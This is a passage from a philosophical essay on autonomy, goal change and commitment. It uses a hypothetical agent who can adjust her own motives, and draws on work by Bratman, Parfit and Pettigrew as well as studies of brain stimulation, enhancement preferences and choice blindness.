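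Dennis, a computer scientist, agrees with Totschnig that AI systems may change their goals, but for partly different reasons. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so no agent can have one. An agent might therefore take an action without foreseeing that it would change the agent's utility function. Real systems also may not simply maximise expected utility. If time is short, an agent may do better to take an action that is good enough than to keep looking for the best one, and a cautious agent may prefer a safe action to a risky one with higher expected utility. Dennis thinks that such systems could sometimes alter their utility functions deliberately.

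Accidental changes wouldn't make an agent more autonomous. If Mara changed a goal by knocking a slider with her elbow, she wouldn't have given herself a law. A deliberate change could make an agent more autonomous, depending on why the agent made it. An agent that changed a goal only because it had run out of time to think would be a poor example of self-government.

Dennis also questions whether full autonomy requires a changeable goal. She imagines an agent with serving humanity as its highest goal and making paperclips as a lesser one. When it judges that people have enough paperclips, it starts making something else. Dennis expects Totschnig to say that this agent still lacks full autonomy, because it can't give up its highest goal. She replies that the agent would be very flexible, that many people would call it fully autonomous, and that philosophers haven't agreed on what autonomy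 is.

She also notes that on some of Totschnig's proposals, an AI's values could never change once it had acquired them. If fixed values are compatible with full autonomy, it is hard to see why a fixed goal that played the same role would not be. Totschnig might answer that an AI would discover its values for itself, whereas its designers would give it the goal, but this difference in origin does not affect whether the AI can change them.

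The content of a goal seems to matter more than whether it is fixed. An agent that wanted to serve humanity would have to work out what is good for people, and it could discover that it had been wrong for years. Dennis accepts that autonomy confined to something as simple as making paperclips seems very weak. An agent with that goal might run its factories brilliantly, but it would have very little to decide about how to live.

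### Keeping a goal by choice

Totschnig objects to goals that an agent can't change, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom describe goals that it could change but wouldn't. An agent can exercise reflective control without changing anything, as Mara does when she thinks about her brother and leaves his slider at 9.

An agent has reflective control over a goal only if her thinking can make a difference to whether she keeps it. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can notice that goal and rewrite it, but it can assess a change only by how many paperclips would result. Unless someone threatens or bribes it, it will nearly always keep the goal. Even if its instrumental reasoning is perfect, it can't discover that paperclips aren't worth making, because it has no other standard for judging the goal. It therefore has little more reflective control over the goal than it would have if its designers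 had locked it.

Parfit's man is better off, because he has other concerns. He minds pain on all other days, and when Tuesday comes he minds it then too. He will keep his indifference if he asks only whether a change would serve his present preferences, but if he asks whether anything about Tuesdays makes their pains matter less, he may find that he has no answer. Mara can ask that sort of question about any of her goals, and she has many other goals to judge each one by, including some about what sort of person to be. If she keeps a goal after judging it this way, she is exercising reflective control.

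Mara would fail at reflective control if she protected her goals by refusing to think about them. She might stop reading anything that questioned whether playing the cello well was worth so many hours, in case it persuaded her. This could be rational for an agent that cares only about keeping its goal. Such an agent has as much reason to avoid a good argument against the goal as to avoid a blow to the head, if either would make it give the goal up. Mara has reason to treat them differently, because the argument might show her that she was wrong about the cello. She can reasonably stay away from a cult that would wear her down until she stopped caring about her brother. But if she avoids a friend because he might be right, she gives up a chance to find out whether her goal is worth keeping.

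## Can plans and commitments bind someone who can change any goal?

Mara can listen to a friend who doubts whether the cello is worth so many hours, but she can't have that conversation every morning and still get through a year's work. Suppose she wants to write a ten-volume cello course for beginners. It will take ten years, and her publisher will print it only as a complete set. To finish it, she has to treat the decision to write it as settled, but the panel would let her stop wanting to write it at any time.

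### Plans and resolutions

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes a plan as something that settles what someone will do, leaves her to work out the means, and rules out options that don't fit. Once Mara has planned the course, she has to choose the pieces for volume one, and she can turn down a summer tour without comparing tours and books from scratch.

On Bratman's view, a person governs herself at a given moment if a coherent practical standpoint, which includes her plans and general policies, guides what she does. To govern herself over a longer period, she must govern herself at each relevant moment, and her plans at different moments must also connect. Bratman compares these connections to the ones between people who act together, such as generations of cathedral builders. The later builders continue the work of the earlier ones, who were counting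 on them to do so.

He returns to Sartre's young man, who must choose between his mother and the resistance. Suppose the young man decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves, although he still thinks neither claim outweighs the other. He governs himself at both moments because each time he acts on something he values. But he governs himself less over time than he would have if he had stuck to his first decision. The same is true of Mara if her settings change with her moods.

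Bratman allows people to change their plans. A law student who learns something new may have conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort law, and her larger plan to take a law degree still connects her earlier and later choices.

Plans are most likely to fail when the planner expects to be tempted. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions formed partly to defeat desires that one fears having later. He thinks people are weak-willed when they unreasonably revise a resolution because of those desires. On this view, a man who believes he should give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent, though not weak-willed. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, may reasonably give up when the thirst becomes extreme.

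Holton also distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who has resolved to give up smoking today. One more cigarette would do her little harm and she would enjoy it, so if she reconsidered, she might reasonably decide to smoke it. It would be odd if her resolution gave her a new reason to abstain, because then people could create reasons just by deciding things. Holton answers that the resolution gives her a reason not to reopen the question. Once she does reopen it, the resolution is only one consideration among many.

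His lecture handout *Strength of Will* (2009) distinguishes two principles that bear on her case. The stronger forbids holding an intention that you believe you ought to revise if you reconsidered it. The weaker forbids only holding an intention that you believe you ought to both reconsider and revise. The smoker's resolution breaks the stronger principle, but it satisfies the weaker one as long as she has good reason not to reconsider.

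### Can Mara release herself?

The panel gives Mara a way round her resolutions. When volume four bores her, she can lower her wish to finish the course from 8 to 0. She then needn't struggle against the boredom or give in to it, because she no longer wants to finish, and she won't feel frustrated.

Thomas Hobbes made a similar point about sovereigns in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, so Hobbes concluded that the sovereign was free of that law even before repealing it: "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". If only Mara is holding herself to the course, she would seem to be equally free.

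Hobbes infers that someone who can release himself isn't bound, which resembles the earlier inference that someone who could change a goal can't take it as given. That inference was too quick, and Hobbes's may be too. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that even a duty that someone owes to her present self, and can waive, may give her a reason to comply. Similarly, a borrower has a reason to repay a debt that the lender could forgive but hasn't.

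Mara's plan can give her reasons to act until she drops it. But a resolution also has to hold when she is tempted to release herself from it. This makes Hobbes's objection, that someone who can release herself is not bound, harder to answer for resolutions than for plans.

Suppose her wish to finish the course has the same chance of surviving each of the ten volumes, whatever happened during the earlier ones. If that chance is 0.99, she will finish about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. If it is 0.93, she will finish about 48 per cent of the time, and if it is 0.80, about 11 per cent.

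She might then have good reason not to begin. Suppose that, by her present goals, each volume she starts counts as a loss of 1 and the complete set as a gain of 20. With a chance of 0.93, her expected loss is about 7.4 and her expected gain about 9.7, so the project is still worth starting. With a chance of 0.80, her expected loss is about 4.5 and her expected gain only 2.1. Someone whose goals lasted no better than that would have to keep to short projects, which would be a real loss of agency even if each change of goal seemed sensible to her when she made it.

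### Changing one's mind for a reason

These figures treat Mara's changes of mind as random events that are equally likely during each volume. If she changes her goals only for reasons, the result can be very different. Suppose there is a 7 per cent chance that the course is a bad idea, and that if it is, she will find out while writing the first volume. If she still wants to finish after that volume, she will want to finish after all the others. She will therefore finish 93 per cent of the time instead of 48, and will give up only when she should.

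As long as she wants to finish, she also has the usual reason to preserve that goal. The low figures are therefore more realistic for someone who uses the panel in passing moods than for someone who uses it after thinking.

People also have limited time for thinking. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* stresses that agents with limited resources often rely on habits of not reconsidering their intentions. An augmented reasoner that could reassess every goal instantly would need such habits less. If nothing relevant had changed, it would usually reach the same answer again. But it would still need to stick to some decisions simply because it had made them, since reassessment can't settle a choice like the young man's. Such choices may be common. According to a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks people often choose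 without judging either option better.

Bratman has another suggestion for people who do reconsider. Suppose you resolve in the morning to drink only one glass at a party. You know that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that you will regret it afterwards if you do. Neither option looks much like self-government, because if you stick to one glass you act against your judgement at the time, and if you drink more you abandon your plan.

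Bratman proposes that people can have governing their own lives over time as an end. He prefers this to the idea that you might simply value steadfastness, which he thinks would be a concern for mental tidiness. If you care enough about governing your own life when you are at the party, your present standpoint will include a reason to keep to one glass, and your judgement about drinking more can change accordingly. Bratman admits that other ends will sometimes outweigh this one.

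An end in his sense is roughly a final goal, so it would have a slider on the panel. Mara could lower it to 0 on the same evening that she gave up the course. She would still care about governing her life over time when she made the change, which would give her a reason not to make it. But she could still give in to a strong enough temptation, and once the slider was at 0, she would have one less reason to undo the change.

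### Locking the panel

Mara could protect the course by putting a lock on the panel that makes her wait thirty days between requesting a change and getting it, and lets her cancel the request in the meantime. If she is bored with volume four for a weekend, she will cancel long before the change takes effect. If she has discovered that the course teaches a harmful way of holding the bow, she will still think so a month later. The lock would therefore prevent most changes prompted by a passing mood, but few that she has a reason to make. If it raised the chance of her wish surviving each volume from 0.93 to 0.99, it would nearly double her chance of finishing.

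Bratman distinguishes self-management from self-government over time. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Bratman counts this as successful self-management but not self-government over time, because the ropes stopped Ulysses from governing himself while the sirens sang.

Mara's lock, if it works as she intends, differs from the ropes that hold Ulysses. He wants to go to the sirens and can't, whereas she still wants to write the course and does so willingly. If she came to think the course was worthless and the lock kept her wanting to write it for another nine years, she would be more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Finishing the course might justify thirty days of that, but not nine years.

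### The Russian nobleman

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who tries to bind himself for life. He expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

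Parfit contrasts the middle-aged Russian with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. Nothing has clouded the Russian's judgement, and we normally think that a person of sound mind can release others from their promises to him. Parfit thinks that if the wife still isn't released, it must be because she made her promise, in a sense, to someone else.

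He defends this by arguing that a person's identity over time consists only in bodily and psychological continuity. The psychological connections can weaken, so we may sometimes describe a life as a series of selves, just as historians divide a country's history into periods. The wife may feel that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she married.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning also undermines the document. If the older man is a different self, the younger one gave away someone else's inheritance, and on Parfit's view nobody can bind another self by a promise. The wife has probably changed a lot in twenty years too, so she may no longer have to keep her younger self's promise. Beck adds that if the change in her husband amounts to a death, she is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent.

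Beck also points out that the older man hasn't lost all his memories, projects and character traits, so some connections remain. The wife may therefore keep some of her obligation, and her husband some of his right to release her from it.

The younger man is the author of the gift. The older man may be the author of his wish to keep the land, if he came to it by rethinking his views on property and politics. If comfort simply wore his ideals away, neither self is the author of that change. When the document takes effect, the older man loses his land by a decision he rejects, and in that respect he governs himself less. But the decision isn't quite a stranger's, since he can remember making it and what seemed to justify it.

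In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard gives a reason not to divide the Russian into separate selves too readily. She argues that even if I am not, in any deep metaphysical sense, the person who will occupy my body later, I have practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent. Mara could hardly begin volume one if she thought a stranger would have to write volume ten. If we treat the Russian as one agent in the same way, he made a serious decision and now disagrees with it. He isn't simply free of that decision, but his wife should at least listen to him.

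With a panel, the young man could have locked his ideals at 9 and given his wife the key. The older man would then have handed over the land gladly. This could be worse for his autonomy than the document, though it seems kinder, because the document takes only his land and leaves him free to think what he likes. With the panel locked, he might accept a good argument against his ideals and still be as devoted to them as before.

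He would do better to let his wife decide when to use the key. He could ask her to refuse if he had merely grown fond of his estates, and to agree if he gave a reason his younger self would have taken seriously. She might judge wrongly, but she could protect him from losing his ideals by neglect without preventing him from learning that they were mistaken.

### Values one has not yet had

The young Russian knew what sort of man he was afraid of becoming, but people often face large choices without knowing what sort of person they might become. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience is about such choices. Herdova used that work to question whether anyone can rationally choose new values.

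McQueen (2017) explains in *Choosing to be changed* that having a child is one of Paul's main examples. People usually want to make such a decision by imagining what each life would be like for them and choosing the better one. But someone who has never been a parent can't know what being one would be like for her, or what she would care about once she was one. Paul concludes that she can't rationally decide this way. She can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, which Paul calls choosing for the sake of revelation.

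Some philosophers deny that there is a problem, for example because people can learn a lot from parents' testimony. McQueen thinks the problem is real, but he thinks revelation should often count for little. He imagines Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. On McQueen's view, her values, commitments and social roles can still give her reasons to go or to stay. She can also explain these reasons to the people her decision affects, who might find curiosity a poor reason.

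At the panel, Mara chooses a change of values directly, rather than undergoing it as a side effect. This removes part of Paul's difficulty, because if Mara adds stamps at 6, she knows exactly which preference will change and by how much. She still doesn't know what it is like to love stamps. Wanting to find out could give her a reason to experiment, but it wouldn't help her decide which passion to try, since loving beetles might be just as revealing.

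McQueen's approach gives her more guidance. Being a teacher gives her reasons to care more about her pupils, but none to care about beetles. The approach helps less if she is thinking of giving up teaching and everything she values about it, because her reasons would come from the identity she might discard. Even if she knew exactly what her later values would be, she would still have to decide how much they should count.

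### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should make such decisions as if for a group of her past, present and future selves. In a 2021 essay of the same name for Open for Debate, he compares the present self to someone who holds an office for a while and then hands it on. The present self must give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them. It may also owe some weight to past selves if it benefits from their sacrifices.

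Pettigrew combines the selves' values by taking a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome, but he uses only the person's current beliefs to judge how likely the outcomes are. According to the University of Bristol's description of the project, averaging is also the most popular way to combine the judgements of a group of experts, such as climate scientists estimating future sea level.

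Suppose Mara is deciding whether to adopt a child. If she adopts, she will come to value being a parent; otherwise her values will stay as they are now. The two possible lives are each scored out of 10 under each set of values.

| Life | Past self's score | Present self's score | Future self's score in that life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Not adopting | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If she gives her past self a weight of 0.2, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.3, adopting scores 0.4 + 1.5 + 2.7 = 4.6. Not adopting scores 1.4 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 6.2, so she shouldn't adopt. If the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, adopting scores 6.5 and not adopting scores 6.1, so she should.

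Pettigrew accepts that our duties to our other selves don't determine the weights exactly, so either choice could be rational. The calculation also assumes that a 9 given by a future parent means as much as a 9 given by Mara now. It is hard to say what would make that true, just as it was hard to compare a theorem with a completed count.

The method becomes riskier when Mara can choose her future self's values directly. Suppose she considers giving up music to sell insurance, a life that her past and present selves would both score at 1. She could set the panel so that her future self would score it at 10. With the second set of weights, this life gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 6.0 = 6.4, which beats the 6.1 for carrying on as she is. Any other life would do equally well if she made herself love it. With the first set of weights, selling insurance would get only 3.7, against 6.2 for carrying on, but she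 would need a reason to prefer those weights.

Pettigrew discusses a related worry about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that someone may later approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. Pettigrew uses his account of weighted selves to look for a better test than later approval. At the panel, though, the same problem returns if the average gives full weight to the new self's approval.

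Mara could reply that she owes consideration to whoever she will become, but has no duty to turn herself into an enthusiastic insurance agent just so that person's values can count. Her future love of insurance should count for something if she has independent reasons to expect it, but not if she would install it only to influence this decision. This requires more than averaging, because she has to judge why a future self would have its values before giving them any weight.

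Weighting is more helpful for people who have already changed. The young Russian gave his older self's wishes no weight, and the older man may be doing the same to him. If the older man still benefits from sacrifices he made when he was young, he has a reason to give the ideals behind them some weight, but not full weight. Similarly, when Mara reaches volume eight and is tired of the course, the seven years of evenings she gave up to get that far give her some reason to finish, but she could still stop if she learned that the course was no good.

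In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) finds it plausible that we can only choose by our present desires and values, though these usually include some openness to change. He considers this only a partial answer for radical enhancement, because it is so unfamiliar, and sees some reason to proceed in small steps. Small steps would suit Mara, because after moving a slider from 4 to 5 she would have a better idea of what 6 would be like. But they can add up to a change she would have refused at the start, as with the nightly cuts to her concern for her brother. She could keep a record of her first settings and compare each new setting with those as well as with last month's. If her earlier self would have objected, she should at least be able to say what she has learned since then.

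## What do studies of people show about control over one's own motives?

Nobody has a panel like Mara's, but some patients have a device that affects their moods and urges in a similar way. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in a chosen part of the brain, and a stimulator in the chest sends them a weak current. As *Losing Meaning* explains, a remote control switches the stimulator on and off and changes its settings. Doctors use the treatment for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and experimentally for depression, anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

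The controls for brain stimulation are much cruder than Mara's. They set the voltage, frequency and width of the electrical pulses, and none of these settings corresponds to a particular goal. According to *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, researchers are far from understanding how the stimulation works, and it changes activity well beyond the part of the brain they target.

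Studies of these patients and experiments on people without implants mostly record what people feel or say about their motives. Someone can feel that a desire is her own and be mistaken, so none of these studies measures authorship directly.

### A patient who asked to be happier

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a case that the neurologist Matthis Synofzik published with Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins in 2012. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe OCD and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had eased his symptoms. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

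| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which also saved battery power. The next day, before going home, the man said he felt fine but wanted a higher voltage because he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for natural changes of mood. The man gave in and went home with the setting at 3 volts. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

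Synofzik and his colleagues argued that patients don't decide how to set a heart pacemaker either. But as Nautilus points out, a patient knows much more about his mood than about his heartbeat. The three doctors saw nothing necessarily unethical in using stimulation to make people happier. They objected that nobody had shown a benefit and that the treatment was very expensive.

The man made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was roughly normal, so we can't easily dismiss it as the product of a high. He also seems to have had no trouble deciding what he wanted, even though his mood had become adjustable. This counts a little against the fear that such a power would leave people confused, but he is only one patient, and he could adjust his mood without putting all his other concerns in question. We can't tell from his happiness ratings whether the happier state would have been more his own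 or less.

Some other cases involve desires as well as moods. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a case report, describes a 28-year-old man whose sex drive rose when the stimulation was set to 3 volts or more and returned to its usual level at 1 volt. This is closer to Mara's panel, because a setting changed how strongly he wanted something. But the stimulation also made him hypomanic (mildly manic), so he couldn't judge the changed desire from an otherwise unchanged state of mind.

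Nautilus also recounts a 1986 case of a woman with chronic pain who could control the current to an electrode in her thalamus. She found the stimulation erotic and turned it up almost to full power. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on her finger. Her family finally pushed her to get help. This is a good reason to fear devices that reward people for using them. Moving a slider on Mara's panel gives her no pleasure in itself, though she could misuse the panel for other reasons.

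It can also be unclear which state a patient should decide in. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became permanently manic under stimulation, and whom medication didn't help. While the device was on, others didn't consider him competent to give consent. The philosopher Kraemer suggested that he might have preferred to keep it on because he felt authentic that way and found his unstimulated life alienating. The 2026 paper calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation, not on anything he said. His own testimony would have helped but not settled the matter. If he had praised the stimulated state while he was in it, the stimulation might have caused the praise, as Mara's new settings caused her approval of the tour.

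### What patients say about living with a stimulator

Philosophers and doctors have written about such questions far more often than they have asked patients about them. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed 77 publications from the previous ten years. It classed 65 as reviews, commentaries and similar texts, ten as interview studies, and two as reporting quantitative data.

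The interview studies are mostly small. Goddard, Viaña and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease about whether they felt estranged from themselves after the operation. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (2024) includes a table of such studies. In one, Merner and colleagues interviewed 52 Parkinson's patients about how much control they wanted over their stimulation and how much they felt they had over their lives. In another, Mosley and colleagues interviewed ten patients about psychiatric symptoms after the operation. The title of that study begins "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down", which suggests that a patient can be very attached to a setting.

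Some patients with stimulators have said they felt like a robot, but *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025), a review, concludes that changes in personality or identity are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary. Many patients attribute these changes to getting better or taking less medication. *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), which combines measurements with interviews of people treated for OCD, describes a "burden of normalcy". Someone whose symptoms lift may want company but be out of practice at making friends, and may no longer know her role in her family. She could feel unlike herself because she has lost an illness her life was organised around, which might also happen if she had recovered without a stimulator.

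Control over a device also depends on other people. A patient with a remote control for a stimulator still needs a working battery and a hospital that can replace it. *Beyond Innovation* (2026) focuses on the burden of maintaining a stimulator in a health service with limited resources. It draws on 45 interviews in Greece between 2016 and 2018, 19 with patients and the rest with carers, activists and health professionals.

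These interviews can show that some people feel estranged or in control, and what that is like. They can't show how common these feelings are, because the samples are small and not random. The feelings also don't settle whether a person's motives are her own, since she could feel like a robot while doing exactly what she had decided to do, or feel like herself while manic.

### Stimulators that adjust themselves

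Newer stimulators measure the patient's brain activity and adjust the current automatically. The American Neurological Association (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved this adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease in 2025. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), eight patients reported their symptoms at home during two weeks of ordinary stimulation and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. As a group they felt better on the adaptive setting, though individual analyses showed clear improvement in only three. Six chose to stay on the adaptive setting. The patients knew which setting they were on, so hope may explain part of the result.

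Goering, Klein and colleagues, in *Staying in the Loop*, worry that using adaptive deep brain stimulators to treat psychiatric disorders could take the patient "out of the loop". *Ethical challenges of adaptive deep brain stimulation* (2026) names two distinctive features of these devices: the patient does not perceive them working, and she shares control of her brain activity with them. It therefore distinguishes kinds of control by their source and by whether the patient perceives them.

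The six patients who kept the adaptive setting presumably wanted to move and feel better, and a device that helped them do so unnoticed doesn't seem to threaten their authorship. Automatic adjustment could matter more when it acts on a goal. Suppose Mara's panel pushed her concern for her brother back up to 9 whenever it slipped. She would have done the same by hand, so the setting would be the one she wanted. But she would never notice the slip, so she would have fewer occasions to think about the goal and would not wonder whether she was tired or something had gone wrong between them.

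Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, tested a 38-year-old man being treated for severe alcohol addiction. He made more careful choices in a gambling task when his brain stimulator was on than when it was off. The stimulation may have removed something that usually kept him from acting on his own judgement, or it may simply have made him cautious, and his choices would look the same either way.

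### What people would change in themselves

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of which traits young, healthy people would be willing to alter. The researchers asked participants how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity, and whether they would take a drug to enhance it. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. They generally rated emotional traits as more fundamental than cognitive ones.

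Carter (2015), in *Putting a Price on Empathy*, reports that people were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental than other traits. Only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait. The worry people mentioned most often was authenticity. People who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it to be legal, but no more likely to want to take it themselves.

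Most of these participants would have refused the kind of change Mara made when she raised her concern for her pupils from 4 to 8. Some may have refused simply because they saw no need to change, rather than out of concern for authenticity. Carter suggests that few people would volunteer for moral enhancement because most don't think they need it. Someone who already considers herself kind has little reason to take a pill for kindness, whatever she thinks about her identity. Mara did have a reason, because she had concluded that she wasn't doing enough for her pupils.

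Riis and colleagues found that people became more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait, social comfort (feeling at ease with new people), when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling who they were rather than enhancing who they were. The usual preference for changing less fundamental traits then disappeared. Carter doubts that a slogan would do as much for a kindness pill, because people consider kindness more fundamental than social comfort.

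The slogan can't have changed what the drug would do to anyone. If the same change seems more authentic when an advertisement describes it as letting one's real self out, the sense of authenticity isn't a very reliable guide. The study, in which no participant took a drug, shows what people are reluctant to change and how easily that reluctance shifts, but not whether someone who took the drug and became kinder would be the source of her own kindness.

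### Which desires people count as the true self

Psychologists have also asked which of a person's traits other people see as her true self. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published three experiments on this in 2014. Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two with 803 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined a person who differed from them in almost every way and whose behaviour had changed, then judged whether the change reflected the person's true self.

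In the first experiment, people were more likely to see the true self in a change for the better than in a change for the worse. Both teams measured this effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting other factors aside. When participants had to choose between the true self and a more superficial "surface self", the effect size was 0.39 in the original and 0.20 in the replication. In the second experiment, which concerned political changes, liberals were more likely to see the true self in a change towards liberal values, and conservatives in a change towards conservative ones. This effect was only 0.04 in the original but 0.35 in the replication. Lee and Feldman altered the rating scale and some of the wording, so we shouldn't give much weight to the exact difference, but both effects replicated.

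Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that the same tendency explains several other patterns in how people judge one another, including judgments about weakness of will. If they are right, an observer's description of what someone is really like partly reflects what the observer thinks is good.

This matters for Frankfurt's theory because its best-known example is an addict who rejects his craving. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, compares three versions of a similar story. In the usual one, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving isn't part of her true self. In the second, she rejects a good desire on reflection. She feels a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to think the aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it just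 as she rejected the craving.

In the third version, neither desire is obviously good or bad. Sandra longs to study one subject, but whenever she thinks about it, she concludes that she should study another. Knobe says that most people see the longing as more truly hers than the conclusion she reached by reflecting. He suspects that philosophers came to connect the true self with reflection because, in ordinary life, the desires people reject on reflection are usually bad.

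This weakens one reason for accepting Frankfurt's theory, since our reaction to the unwilling addict may depend more on the drug than on the addict's view of it. It doesn't refute the theory, which is about when a person's will is free rather than what most people say. People may also be answering a different question. Sandra's longing could be the deeper and older part of her, while her decision to study the other subject is something she did. If so, the longing might belong more to her true self even though she is more fully the author of the decision.

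The experiments give Mara a reason to be careful with other people's verdicts about who she really is. After she has spent a year on tour, a friend who values teaching may tell her that she isn't herself any more, while her agent says she has finally become who she always was. Neither has direct knowledge of her mind. The friend may still be right that Mara has changed for the worse, and Mara should listen to that, but it is a different complaint from saying that she isn't herself.

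### Reasons for choices people did not make

Mara might expect to do better than her friends because she knows her own reasons. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how well people know theirs. They showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

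Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, reports that students failed to notice 308 of 354 swaps (87 per cent), a failure researchers call choice blindness. When the researchers described the trick and asked the students whether they would have noticed it, the vast majority were confident they would. According to the University of Central Florida's *Thinking and Intelligence*, students voiced suspicions about another 10 per cent or so of the swaps afterwards.

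Students also gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* notes that some described features that only the face they were shown instead had, which can't have been why they chose the original. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* recounts that researchers found no significant difference between explanations for real and swapped choices on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion.

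Later experiments have produced the effect in consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, as *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes, so it isn't limited to photographs of strangers, which people may not care much about. As that paper's title states, forgetting the original choice isn't enough to cause the effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that some of them covertly detect swaps they don't mention.

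Believing that one chose something may also make one like it more. Psychologists used to study this by having people rate pictures, choose between two of them and rate them all again. As Johansson (2013) explains, Chen objected that this design can't separate a real effect of choosing from a statistical artefact, because people may have chosen a picture they already liked slightly more than their first rating showed. Secretly swapping the pictures helps with this problem, because people then come to like one they had turned down. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites reports of such changes in preference, and of people reversing moral attitudes they had stated moments earlier.

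Suppose a fault made Mara's log show that she had raised her concern for her pupils to 8, when she had left it at 4. She might explain persuasively why she had raised it, and even start to care about them more, but her explanation would be poor evidence of what had happened that evening. These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation isn't enough to establish why someone chose as she did. They don't show that people choose without reasons, since a student may have had a good reason for preferring the first face and then failed to notice that she was defending the second.

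### Does agency need accurate self-knowledge?

In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris accepts findings of this sort and asks what they imply for the kind of agency that makes people morally responsible, which requires more than pursuing goals. His main example is that candidates can gain several percentage points by being listed first on the ballot. Hardly anyone would give that as a reason for their vote. Doris says that if a candidate's position on the ballot decided your vote, your own judgement seems to have played no part in it.

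He calls an influence like this a defeater, meaning a cause of someone's behaviour that she wouldn't accept as a reason for it if she knew. A sceptic can then argue as follows:

1. If a defeater is at work, the person isn't exercising agency.
2. We can't confidently rule out defeaters in any particular case.
3. So we are never justified in saying that someone exercised agency.

The sceptic doesn't need to claim that defeaters are common. Most of the known effects are small, but this does little to answer the sceptic, because several could act on the same decision. Doris compares them with aspirin, whose correlation with a lower risk of heart attack is only about 0.02 but which still saves some lives. Feeling in control doesn't rule out defeaters either, because people seem to feel in control even of chance events. Computers pick the numbers on only 10 to 20 per cent of lottery tickets around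 the world, apparently because many players trust themselves to pick better ones.

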